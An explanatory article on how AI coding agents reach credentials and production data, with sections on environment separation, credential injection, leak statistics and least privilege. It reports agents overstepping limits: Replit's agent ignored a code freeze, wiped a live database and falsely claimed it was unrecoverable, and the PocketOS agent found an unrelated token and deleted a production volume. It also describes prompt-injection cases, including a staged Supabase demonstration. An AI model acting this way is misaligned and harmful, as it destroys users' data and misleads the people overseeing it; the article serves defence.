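Terok's safeguards offer the least protection in the rest of the world, which includes the booking site's cloud providers. The firewall can keep guest records from going to an unapproved server, and review can catch malicious code before it reaches users, but neither stops a request to delete a database at a provider the user has approved. Vyskočil and colleagues also assume that nothing can break out of the container, and they report no tests of the safeguards against attacks.

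The gateway is the most promising idea for this problem because it gives the agent a copy to work on instead of the original. If the agent ruins its copy of the repository, the team loses very little. A database can be copied too.

### Separating development from production

Software teams have long kept separate environments, which are copies of an application's resources for different stages of work. Developers try things out in the development environment, and real customers use production. The guesthouse owner could have a development database of invented bookings and a production database of her guests' real ones.

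The word "environment" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. Anthropic and OpenAI both use it for the configuration of a sandbox (its network access, variables and setup script), which determines where code runs. It can also mean development or production, which determines which data the code can reach. An agent in a sealed virtual machine can still erase the guest list if it holds the production password. If an agent runs on a laptop without a sandbox and has only the development password, it can wreck the laptop but not the guest list.

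An accident at Replit in July 2025 shows the difference. Replit's coding agent builds applications and hosts them in the company's cloud. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which by his account held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then produced a message saying, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data. He recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

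Better machine isolation would not have protected the live data. The code ran on Replit's computers without harming them, but the agent was working directly on that data, so a mistake during development also affected production. The data's only protection was an instruction in ordinary language, and Vyskočil and colleagues observe that agents obey such instructions only some of the time.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He said Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically and was working on staging environments, where teams can test a release before customers see it. He also pointed to one-click restoration from backups and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without it changing their code.

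The separation addresses the cause because a bad command in development now affects development data. The planning mode improves on Lemkin's request for a freeze, as long as the software withholds the tools instead of just instructing the agent not to use them. Backups are a last resort, but they saved Lemkin's data.

Separating the sandbox from production still leaves a risk at release. A new version of an application often changes the structure of its database, and the production database then needs the same change. If the agent wrote a change that deletes a column, the release deletes that column from the live data too. Somebody has to read these changes before the release, but that is much less work than watching every command.

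### What Stripe enforces

Banna, who leads Stripe Projects, announced named environments in June 2026. He wrote that agents default to the development environment, so even an agent that goes off-script "won't access or impact your production environment". He is promising a barrier as well as a default, but Stripe's documentation doesn't describe a barrier.

In the 24 November 2026 version of its documentation, Stripe explains that each copy of a project has an active environment. Commands that add services or fetch credentials apply to that environment. The user switches environments by running `stripe projects env use` followed by a name. Stripe's August command reference, *projects env*, lists no approval step or special permission for switching. The agent uses the same command-line tool as its user, so it can also switch environments.

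An agent might switch environments without meaning to, because creating an environment also makes it active. One of Stripe's examples creates `development` and then `production`, so anyone who follows it ends up in production. Stripe's documentation also describes an initial environment called `default`, and a user who wants `development` has to create it. Perhaps some agent integrations choose development for the user, as Banna suggests, but none of the tool's documented commands keeps them there.

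An agent can also add production resources to a development environment. The command `stripe projects env add` adds an existing resource to the active environment, which puts that resource's credentials in the environment's local file. Banna presents sharing resources between environments as a feature, and it is convenient for some services, but sharing the guest database would undo the separation between development and production. `stripe projects remove` accepts the name of any resource in the project, and no documented rule requires that resource to belong to the active environment.

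If the development and production databases have different passwords, the provider will reject the development password for the production database. But the user can't rely on the agent having only the development password, because it can ask Stripe's tool for the production one.

The default still helps prevent accidents, because most of them don't involve a determined effort to reach production, and an agent that starts in the right place will often stay there. It protects much less against an agent that decides the fix has to be made in production, or one that is following planted text.

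To make the default a barrier, the owner would have to prevent the agent from switching to production. She could use a separate Stripe account for development, linked to separate provider accounts, and never sign in to the production Stripe account on the agent's machine. The agent could then run any command without reaching production resources. She would have more accounts to manage, which Stripe Projects was meant to avoid, and this may seem excessive for a small guesthouse until its database holds real guests' data.

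### Private data, outside text and a way out

A single bad request can cause deletion, but an outsider can steal data by planting text only if three conditions hold: the agent has access to private data, it reads text that the outsider can write, and it can send information somewhere the outsider can get it. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in a June 2025 essay that Goel cites.

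The agent that read the planted note in the guesthouse's "special requests" box had the guest list, a stranger's text and the email key. This combination usually builds up by accident, as users add connections that each seem reasonable at the time.

In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated the problem in an invented customer-support system that used Supabase, a database provider, and its MCP server. A developer's coding agent had broad access to the database, including tables that customers could not see. The agent followed instructions in a customer's support message and copied private records into the support conversation, where that customer could read them.

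The agent could read both the private records and the stranger's message through the database connection. It could also leak the records through that connection, by writing them to a table that the customer could see. A network rule that allowed connections only to Supabase would not have stopped the leak. This was a staged demonstration, and no real customer lost data.

Supabase had already begun encouraging developers to use a read-only mode. It also wrapped database query results in text telling the model not to follow instructions found inside them. A Supabase engineer wrote on Hacker News that the demonstrated attack stopped working after these changes, but he described them as mitigations and conceded that prompt injection in general remains unsolved. Supabase also advises developers to limit the connection to one project and keep it away from production data.

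Read-only mode is the stronger of the two changes because it stops data from leaving through the database. But it doesn't stop data from leaving through an email tool in the same session, and an agent can't use read-only mode while setting up a database. Like the filter in Goel's experiment, the wrapping relies on a model to recognise bad text. It may well work better than that filter, but it is still unwise to rely on it alone.

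Switching off an agent's network access also removes a way for data to leave, but the agent may still read untrusted text. When Codex runs on a user's own machine, for example, it searches a stored index of web pages by default. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to planted instructions but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

Keeping real data away from the agent is the most dependable of these measures, because an agent that follows a planted note can then leak only invented guest details. The guesthouse owner can easily do this while the site is being built. It becomes harder when a real booking fails and she wants the agent to find out why, because the agent may need to read that booking, including the note planted in the special requests box.

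## Where credentials are kept and who can read them

An agent that works only with made-up bookings still needs the password to the development database, and the finished site needs the password to the production database. Custody of a credential means storing it and controlling who can read it and who can use it. Permission to read a credential is separate from permission to use it, though most setups grant both together.

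Anyone who can read a secret can copy it, and a copied bearer token works from any machine until it expires or somebody revokes it. If people can only use a secret through a program that holds it, they lose access when the program rejects their requests. For example, the guesthouse's booking site uses the database password to look up free rooms for customers, who never see the password. An agent could work the same way, but it can usually read the password too.

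### The path of one database password

If the agent adds the guest database through Stripe Projects, the provider creates the database with a user name and password. According to Stripe's documentation of 24 November 2026, the command-line tool then fetches the password from the provider, saves an encrypted copy in a local file called `.projects/vault/vault.json`, and stores the password in Stripe's Secret Store. It also writes the password in plain text to `.env`, a file of names and values that the application reads when it runs on the owner's machine.

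The live site runs on the hosting company's servers, so it can't read a file on her laptop. Stripe's tool doesn't send credentials to the host, so somebody has to add the password to the host's settings. Stripe points out that many providers have command-line tools that can import a `.env` file, and an agent can run those too.

By launch day, the password is stored in the Secret Store, the vault file, the `.env` file and the host's settings, and the provider keeps its own record for checking it. A teammate who joins the project and pulls its credentials gets another vault file and another `.env` file.

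Encrypting the vault file protects the password if a thief gets only that file, perhaps from a backup. It doesn't keep the password from the agent, which can run `stripe projects env --pull` to write it out in plain text. Stripe also adds the vault and the `.env` files to `.gitignore`, the list of files that stay out of the shared code repository. This prevents a very common leak, in which a developer publishes a password along with the code.

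The Secret Store lets the owner recover her credentials on a new laptop, but a central store is also an attractive target for attackers. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that it had detected unauthorized access to its customers' stored secrets and advised them to replace their keys (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026). GitGuardian's researchers found a bug in Smithery, a registry that also hosts MCP servers, which exposed a token that gave control of more than 3,000 servers and access to the keys of thousands of customers (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Neither case involved Stripe, and neither account shows that anyone misused all the exposed secrets.

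### Why the agent can open the file

Stripe's tool creates the `.env` file with permissions `600`, which means that only the owner's account on the computer can read or change it. But the operating system applies these permissions by account, regardless of which program opens the file. An agent that the owner starts from her own terminal normally runs under her account, so it can open any file that she can.

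`stripe projects env` lists the names of the variables and hides their values, but the agent can still print the whole file that contains them with an ordinary command.

A user or toolmaker can instruct the agent never to display secret values. This is worth doing because it probably prevents many careless exposures, but the operating system doesn't enforce it, and the agent may lose track of the instruction in a long session or follow planted text that contradicts it. To enforce the rule, the owner would have to run the agent under a different account that can't read the secrets file, or in a container without the file. A cloud session that starts from a fresh copy of the repository also lacks the file, because `.gitignore` kept it out, but that protection ends if someone pastes the same values into the session's settings.

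An agent can also expose a password without opening the file. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that third parties write for agents. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found, though this figure doesn't measure how likely a particular skill is to leak. Agent software typically passes a script's printed output to the model, so a script that prints a database address containing a password for debugging puts that password into the conversation. Kenney and colleagues explain that it can then spread to the conversation history, logs, stored memories and code that the agent writes later.

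Every other program running under the owner's account can read the file, including the MCP servers she installs for her agent. In *Scanning the Harness* (2026), Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues examined agent configurations in public repositories. Of the 1,063 setups that configured MCP servers, 24.5% named at least one package without fixing its version, so a later installation could run different code from what the user first tried. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone had exploited the unfixed versions, and their search favoured repositories that advertise agent tools.

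Attackers have exploited this kind of access. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware used the AI command-line tools it found there to search for secrets.

### What the leak figures measure

Ganesan's November 2026 paper also collects the most often quoted figures about agents and credentials. It cites 28.65 million new secrets leaked on public GitHub in 2025, an 81% rise in leaked secrets for AI services, and 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files. It adds that 88% of open-source MCP servers require credentials, 53% rely on static keys and 8.5% use OAuth. All of these figures come from two companies that sell products to address the problem, and the underlying studies support narrower claims than a reader would infer from the numbers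 alone.

The GitHub figures come from GitGuardian, which scans public commits (saved changes to code) for text in the format of a known provider's key. It uses a machine-learning model to assess less distinctive strings, such as passwords. For the 2026 edition, it improved its filter for false alarms and reprocessed its data back to 2021, which makes comparisons between years more reliable. GitGuardian reports precision of about 99%, based on an internal evaluation.

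The number of secrets in public commits rose by 34% in a year, mainly because people published more code. The number of public commits rose by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The rise in secrets therefore isn't evidence that people became more careless with the average commit.

GitGuardian found that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. These full-year figures overstate the gap at the end of the year, because Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, roughly the human rate. Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long for much of the year, and longer commits have more room for mistakes.

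GitGuardian counted 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it found them. Some of the others may also have worked, because GitGuardian has no automatic test for many kinds of credential. The count doesn't cover private files, and nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many configuration files contained no secret. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, some of which show users how to put a key directly into the configuration file.

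The figures on MCP servers come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), published by the security company Astrix. Skverer collected 5,205 code repositories, about 30% of which turned out not to be MCP servers, although Ganesan describes the report as an analysis of 5,205 servers. He had a language model read each project's README file, the introductory page for users, and classify the credentials it mentioned. The sample leaned towards popular projects, and nobody checked how the servers behaved when running.

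The model also put 26.4% of the servers in an "unknown" category, although their README files mentioned credentials. If all of them used OAuth, which is unlikely, OAuth's share would rise from 8.5% to about 35%, still below the 53% for static keys. The ranking therefore looks reasonably safe, but 8.5% is too precise an estimate of OAuth's share.

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) attributes the static keys to the many services behind MCP servers that don't support OAuth. The protocol added OAuth support in March 2025, but servers for those services still have to ask users for API keys. Skverer's figures are a year old and describe published code, whereas *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) used security search engines to find 7,973 live servers. A study of running servers is a better guide to what an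 agent will encounter when it connects to a cloud service.

In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through infected software packages and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed what it took from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Ganesan leaves out that figure, but it may be the most useful one for the guesthouse owner. The sample doesn't represent typical laptops, because 59% of the machines were used to automatically test and build software. Still, eight copies is plausible given how a single database password moves through Stripe's tool.

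### Adding the key outside the sandbox

Credential injection gives an agent the use of a key without letting it read the key. Cloudflare offers this for its sandboxes, and in the example it published in 2026 an agent fetches code from a company's private repository:

1. The developer stores the key outside the sandbox and writes a rule for the repository's address.
2. The agent's code sends an ordinary request to that address, with no key in it.
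3. A proxy outside the sandbox intercepts the request, adds a header containing the key, and forwards it.
4. The repository checks the key and sends its answer back to the sandbox.

The agent gets the code it asked for. If planted text tells it to print the key, it has no key to print.

Some programs won't start if they can't find a key. For Docker's sandboxes, Docker's *Credentials* describes giving the program a dummy value, such as `proxy-managed`, and having the proxy supply the real key in outgoing requests.

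In Claude Code's cloud environments, Anthropic calls these keys network secrets. As of December 2026, the user enters a key and the hosts that should receive it. When a session sends a request to one of those hosts, Anthropic's proxy adds the key after the request has left the virtual machine. But anyone who uses the environment can read its environment variables, and Anthropic warns users not to put secrets in them.

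Network secrets have side effects a user might not expect. Listing a host for a secret generally lets sessions reach that host even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block it. Until someone deletes the secret, it also applies to every session in the environment, whoever started the session, so a colleague in a shared environment can use a key she can't read. Setup scripts don't get the secret, because they run before Claude Code connects to the proxy. A user whose script needs to download from a private source may be tempted to put the key in an environment variable instead.

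Injection also has to put the key where the provider requires it. When Kenney and colleagues tried to reach FRED, an economic data service, their system put the key in a header instead of in the web address, as FRED requires. The request failed without leaking anything.

A proxy can add the keys for the booking site's email provider and host because both accept web requests. But applications usually connect to a database such as PostgreSQL through the database's own protocol, which has no web header to add a key to. The owner would need a proxy that understands that protocol or a database that also accepts web requests. Otherwise the database password, which protects the project's most sensitive data, still ends up in the sandbox.

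### Misusing a key without reading it

Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, tested whether injection hides the key, using their company's own product, Corvic Security Vault. On 27 September 2026, they ran a fixed set of 16 checks from inside the sandbox, after writing down the result they expected from each.

All 16 checks gave the expected results. They searched for the key where a program would normally find one, including environment variables and twelve common file locations. They also sent requests to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, to test whether the proxy added the key to requests bound for the wrong destination. Finally, they confirmed that an authorised request to GitHub succeeded, since a sandbox with no network connection would have passed most of the other checks.

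This is decent evidence that the product hides keys from ordinary code, but much weaker evidence that it hides them from a determined attacker. The researchers didn't test redirects or a permitted destination that had become malicious. They also didn't have an agent read planted text, a test they name as the most valuable next step.

The researchers don't claim that hiding the key is enough. They scored eight threats before and after adding the vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. The score for a secret that a user pastes into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. For planted instructions it fell from 25 to 12, and for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. The scores are their own judgements and the exact numbers mean little, but the order makes sense, because an agent can use a key with permission to delete the database to do so whether or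 not it can read the key.

The note planted in the "special requests" box would still work if a proxy injected every key, because the proxy would add valid keys to the agent's requests. The stranger would get the guest list without any key leaking. But he couldn't come back next week with a copied key and take the new bookings. His access would end when the owner ended the session, unless he had used it to set up more lasting access.

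A proxy protects the key in an outgoing request, but when an agent setting up cloud services creates a database or another API key, the provider often returns the new password or key in its reply. Unless the proxy also removes secrets from replies, an agent that never sees its first key can use it to get a second one that it can read. A provider with a diagnostic page that repeats the headers it receives could also expose the original key.

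Anthropic's GitHub proxy gives the sandbox a limited credential and swaps it for the user's real GitHub token outside the sandbox, so the agent can't copy the token. But by December 2026 the proxy didn't limit which branch a session could update, and Anthropic told users who wanted that limit to set it on GitHub.

An agent is only partly safe with a key it never sees. Injection prevents the agent from copying the key, which matters because a copied key is hard to get back. But during the session, the agent can still do anything that both the key and the proxy allow. Further protection has to come from narrower permissions or a check on each action.

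### Credentials that expire or resist copying

The simplest way to make a copied credential less valuable is to have it expire soon. GitGuardian retested keys that it had confirmed as working when they leaked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. If those keys had lasted an hour, nearly all would have been useless by the time anyone found them.

Short-lived credentials have to be renewed, so whatever can renew them is more valuable to a thief than the credentials themselves. With AWS's agent login, a thief who copies only the current credential can use it for at most 12 hours. One who can run commands on the agent's machine may have access for much longer, because the machine can keep renewing the login for 90 days. Even a credential that expires in an hour gives a thief enough time to copy data such as a guest list.

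Workload identity lets a running program (a workload) get access without a stored secret, so the owner has no password to put in a file or forget about. The platform that runs the program signs a statement of what the program is and where it is running. The program presents this statement to the provider, which exchanges it for a short-lived credential. GitGuardian recommends SPIFFE, an open standard for such statements, as a replacement for long-lived keys.

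Workload identity identifies the calling program, which can be too coarse for an agent. Any code inside the workload, including a malicious package, can request the same credential, so Kenney and colleagues checked whether code in their sandbox could reach the addresses where cloud platforms issue such credentials. Ganesan says workload identity systems also work poorly on developers' laptops and include no step for a person's approval.

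A hardware-bound key can't leave the device. A security chip creates and stores the key, so malware that copies every file on the device doesn't get it. To log in, the device has the chip sign a fresh challenge from the provider, which proves that the chip holds the key without revealing it. Passkeys, which many people now use instead of passwords, can work this way.

A person has to approve each use of a passkey with a gesture such as a fingerprint scan, so an agent can't use one unattended. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator is a design for a version that agents could use. A program on the agent's machine, outside the agent's control, has the machine's chip create a different key for each service. The owner uses her own passkey to sign a "mandate" that lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.

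To act on a service, the agent asks a separate program to sign the request. The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection and gives it to this program. A planted note can still persuade the model to contact a fake email provider, but the agent has no key for that address. If the action needs approval, the owner gets a summary on her phone. The service then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key, so a copied token is useless without that key.

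The design is appealing, but Ganesan hasn't built it. He reports no measurements of speed, usability or security, and supports the design with an informal argument and a comparison with five past incidents. He judges that it would have blocked three of them, including the Nx attack, and contained the other two. These judgements assume that the services involved had adopted the system and that no old keys remained on the developers' disks. For a service that hadn't adopted it, the authenticator would have to fall back on an ordinary token that the model can't access.

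Ganesan acknowledges other weaknesses. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked the chip for a signature, so malware running under the owner's account might pass as the agent. An attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check altogether. People may also approve requests on their phones without reading them, and an agent that follows planted text can still misuse any service the mandate allows.

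| Form of credential | Can the agent read it? | What a thief gains by copying from the agent | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API key in `.env` | Yes | Use from anywhere until revocation | Very little, which is why it is so common |
| Injected API key | No, unless a reply reveals it | Nothing, though the stored original is still a bearer token | A proxy has to support each provider's method |
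| Short-lived token | Usually | Use until it expires | Something has to renew it |
| Workload identity | Usually the resulting token | Use until that token expires | The provider has to trust the platform |
| Hardware-bound key | No | Nothing usable without the device | Services have to support it, and the agent version is only a design |

### The running site needs its own credentials

Most of these methods protect the agent's session. The booking site has to keep working after the session ends, and it needs the production database password each time a guest looks for a room. The password therefore has to be available to the site, even if it was hidden from the agent during development.

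Developers usually store the production password in the host's settings, and the host passes it to the application as an environment variable. The application's code, which the agent writes, can read that variable. An agent that has never seen the password could therefore add a page that displays it, publish the new version and open the page. It could do this without malicious intent, because printing all the settings is a common way to find out why a site won't start.

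A vault doesn't entirely solve this either, because the program still holds the secret while it runs. Skverer's study came with a free tool that fetches an MCP server's key from a vault when the server starts, so the key doesn't have to be stored in a file on the machine. The tool then puts the key in the server's environment variables, where the running server needs it. A website that fetches its password from a vault has the same exposure.

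Workload identity can help when the host and the database company trust each other, as two services in the same cloud often do. The site proves where it is running and receives a temporary database credential. But the guesthouse buys its services from four companies, and each would have to accept the host's statements. The site will need an ordinary key for any company that doesn't.

It is more practical to give the agent and the site different credentials. The agent gets the development password. The owner enters the production password in the host's settings herself, using a login that the agent doesn't have, and somebody reads the agent's code before it goes live. That review is easy to skip, but without it the agent can publish code that reads the production password.

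Separate credentials also make it easier to replace one after a leak. Stripe's `rotate` command gets a new password from the provider and updates the local `.env` file, but the user has to update the host's settings. Suppose the booking site and the agent share a password, and the owner replaces it because the agent printed it in a log. The site may then lose access to its database until she updates the host. GitGuardian thinks this kind of breakage is why so many teams leave a leaked key in place. If the agent has its own password, she can replace it without interrupting bookings.

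## Permissions wider than the task

Even a password that only the agent uses may let it do far more than its job requires. Suppose the guesthouse owner asks her agent to add a question about pets to the booking form. The agent only has to change one table in the development database, but its password probably lets it erase every table there.

The principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the permissions their work requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, and hardly anyone in security disputes it. People still break it all the time because a broad permission works at the first attempt, without the errors that a narrow one often produces.

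### Mandate and authority

Applying the principle to an agent means comparing what the user asked it to do with what it can do. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) calls these the mandate and the effective authority.

The mandate comes from the user's instructions and any company policies and approved exceptions. These may support an action (creating a database for the booking site), contradict it, or leave its status unknown (deleting an old database). Salomon and colleagues would have someone review an unknown case rather than automatically treat it as a violation.

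An agent's effective authority is everything it can bring about with its tools, credentials and connections, except what a working control blocks. This can exceed the permissions listed on any one credential, as with the booking site's hosting token.

The paper's title refers to CVE numbers, the public identifiers for flaws in particular products. When a product has such a flaw, its maker ships a fix and customers install it. No company can ship a fix for an overly powerful token that somebody left on a laptop, since every product involved is working as documented. Salomon and colleagues want security teams to track these situations anyway, under the name "agentic posture vulnerability". They set four conditions:

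1. The arrangement lasts beyond a single event or session.
2. It applies to a kind of task that people approve or routinely expect.
3. The agent can cause something consequential.
4. That effect exceeds the mandate, lacks a check that should come before it, or leaves too little evidence for anyone to establish what happened and who was responsible.

Nothing has to have gone wrong yet. The paper names six recurring patterns, which overlap. The examples here apply them to the booking site.

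| Pattern | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe agency configuration | The agent runs every command without asking, on a machine that can reach the live site |
| Unreviewed installed capability | A freelancer adds a plug-in that can send email, and nobody checks it |
| Over-broad connector authority | The database connector can delete tables, though the agent only has to read them |
| Unmediated credential access | The agent can read a permanent key that it needs for five minutes |
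| Unobserved execution reach | The agent can change the host's settings through a route that leaves no usable record |
| Collapsed environment boundaries | An ordinary development session can open the production database |

The evidence for this is thin. Salomon and colleagues offer one anonymised case, in which three developers on a team had switched off approval for individual commands on machines that held credentials for production databases. While debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. The developers had just made both tables as temporary ones and meant to rebuild them, so no production data was lost, but nothing in the setup would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

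The underlying records are confidential, so outsiders can't check the story, and all three researchers work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents. They say that the paper doesn't measure how common the problem is, and that excessive permissions are an old weakness. They propose to test whether tracking the problem under a new name helps security teams.

The distinction is useful even without the label, and it gives a better test of whether the problem is fixed. If the two agents never delete another table, that could be luck. The team has to retry the deletion from every affected setup and confirm that the database blocks it or that something independent of the agent must approve it first.

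### The PocketOS deletion

An incident at PocketOS on 24 April 2026 made this problem famous. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database on a volume (a disk rented over the internet) hosted by Railway, a cloud hosting company.

Jer Crane, the founder, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. By his account, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, the copy of the application used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

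Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains with Railway's command-line tool. He writes that he did not know it could do anything else and that Railway gave no warning. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, and Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

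The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild those records from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He had contacted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

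Crane had good reason to be angry and had already contacted lawyers, so his judgements of the two vendors call for some caution. But Railway confirms his description of the request.

#### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether environments shared the volume's ID. Crane calls this a written confession, and the press repeated the phrase.

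The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation based on the conversation, and this question invited an admission of guilt. The session's log can confirm or refute parts of the reply, such as whether the agent opened the documentation, but it can't show that a "guess" produced the decision.

The rule that the agent says it broke is also narrower than Crane suggests. As the agent quotes it, the rule forbids destructive `git` commands unless the user asks for them, and deleting a volume isn't a `git` command. A sensible reader would extend the rule to cover the deletion, but people who write rules for agents should notice that the damage came through a tool the rule didn't name.

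#### Railway's account and the recovery

In Railway's report, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He explains that Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed. A token could cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, down to a single environment, and this one covered the account. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave tokens too much access.

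Both have a point. Railway let customers limit where a token worked, but apparently not which operations it could perform. Crane could have limited his token to one project, but not to managing domains, which is all he thought it could do.

Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not the customer has set up any backups, but he doesn't explain exactly how Railway restored this database.

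Some widely available reports predate the recovery. A trade article in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) predicts weeks of reconstruction. It also dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the correct date.

When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. Without an explanation from Cursor, outsiders can't tell whether PocketOS had those guardrails on, or whether the guardrails failed to detect that an ordinary web request was dangerous.

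### What would have stopped it

Crane blames several failures. Considering the possible safeguards separately is more useful, because some would have prevented the deletion, while others would only have made it easier to recover from.

A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, since Railway would have refused the request. Other providers do offer such limits. As of May 2026, DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* lists permissions by type of resource and by action, so a customer can leave out permission to delete. According to the same page, though, a customer who picks "Full Access" also automatically grants access to any API functions DigitalOcean adds later.

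According to Railway's *Public API* as of 22 November 2026, Railway still limits its dashboard tokens only by where they work, not by which actions they allow. Even the narrowest kind, a project token, might not have helped PocketOS. In September, a Railway customer, 0xsikipon, reported in the forum post *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project tokens can create and delete volumes. Businesses mostly attach custom domains to their live sites, so if Crane had chosen a project token for that job, it would probably have been one for production, and the agent could have used it to delete the same volume.

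The customer who wrote the post was complaining that project tokens can't rename a volume, and that only a workspace or account token would work. Small gaps like this push careful people towards broad tokens, which tend to stay on the disk after the renaming is done.

PocketOS kept staging separate from production, and the agent was working in staging, but the account token also worked in production. If the machine had held only a staging token, Railway should have rejected any request to delete a production volume.

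How a staging fix reached production is still a little unclear. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is that volume in one environment. The agent may have picked an ID that covered more than the staging copy. Its explanation suggests this, but Abdelwahab doesn't say whether it did. Either way, an agent shouldn't be able to destroy a business by misreading an ID.

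**Delayed deletion.** Delaying a deletion gives somebody time to reverse it. Crane noticed within minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), that customer asks Railway to recover it. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard.

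Railway closed this gap within about a week of the PocketOS deletion. In *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, Railway wrote, "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". Curl is the command-line program the agent used. Volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too. In August, Railway's page on managing volumes still carried a warning that such a deletion was permanent, with no mention of the delay.

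The change covers only volume deletion. An agent with the database password can still delete every table in the database, and because the volume stays in place, there is no pending deletion to cancel. Wiping a volume also seems to fall outside the delay. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after accidentally replacing a volume in May, and was told on Railway's forum that the 48-hour window applied only if the old volume had been deleted, not wiped.

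**Separate backups.** Crane's best criticism concerns backups, which protect against accidental deletion only if the accident doesn't delete them too. Railway's documentation had warned customers about this problem months before the incident. Abdelwahab says Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well, but as of August Railway still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

A customer can fix this without waiting for the provider. The guesthouse owner could export her database every night to storage at another company, using a login that the agent has never had. If the agent then destroyed everything at the database provider, she would lose at most a day of bookings. She should also try restoring a copy occasionally, because people often don't discover that a backup is broken until they need it.

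An agent that stopped at the credential mismatch and asked Crane what to do would have prevented the whole episode, including the lost Saturday. No other safeguard here would have taken him so little effort. He had tried to get this behavior by paying for what he considered the best model available and giving it explicit safety rules.

An owner can check in a minute whether a token can delete a volume. It's harder to rely on the agent, because newer models may well delete one by mistake less often, but she can't know in advance that hers never will. Even a very careful model would not have stopped a thief who had copied the token from Crane's laptop.

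For a small business with limited time, separate backups should come first because they work regardless of which credential or mistake caused the loss. Narrower tokens should come next because they also prevent the hours of disruption before anyone can restore a backup.

### Railway's advice to agents

Abdelwahab would like agents to connect through Railway's MCP server instead of the raw API. The user signs in with a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use. The tokens are short-lived, and no token file stays on the disk. This is a real improvement, but he overstates it when he says that because the server offers a fixed set of tools, "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue". A fixed set of tools can include harmful ones, and an agent that can run commands can bypass the server if it finds an old token on the machine, as the PocketOS agent did.

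Railway also publishes instructions for agents. As of August 2026, it tells them to choose the narrowest token that does the job, but the table directly below this advice recommends account tokens, the broadest type, for "local development". Coding agents do much of their work on developers' own machines, so a user who follows the table may end up with the same kind of token that Crane had.

The names of the other token types can also mislead. Railway says to treat a "workspace token" as equivalent to an administrator's access to the workspace, because it reaches every project there, although the name sounds more limited.

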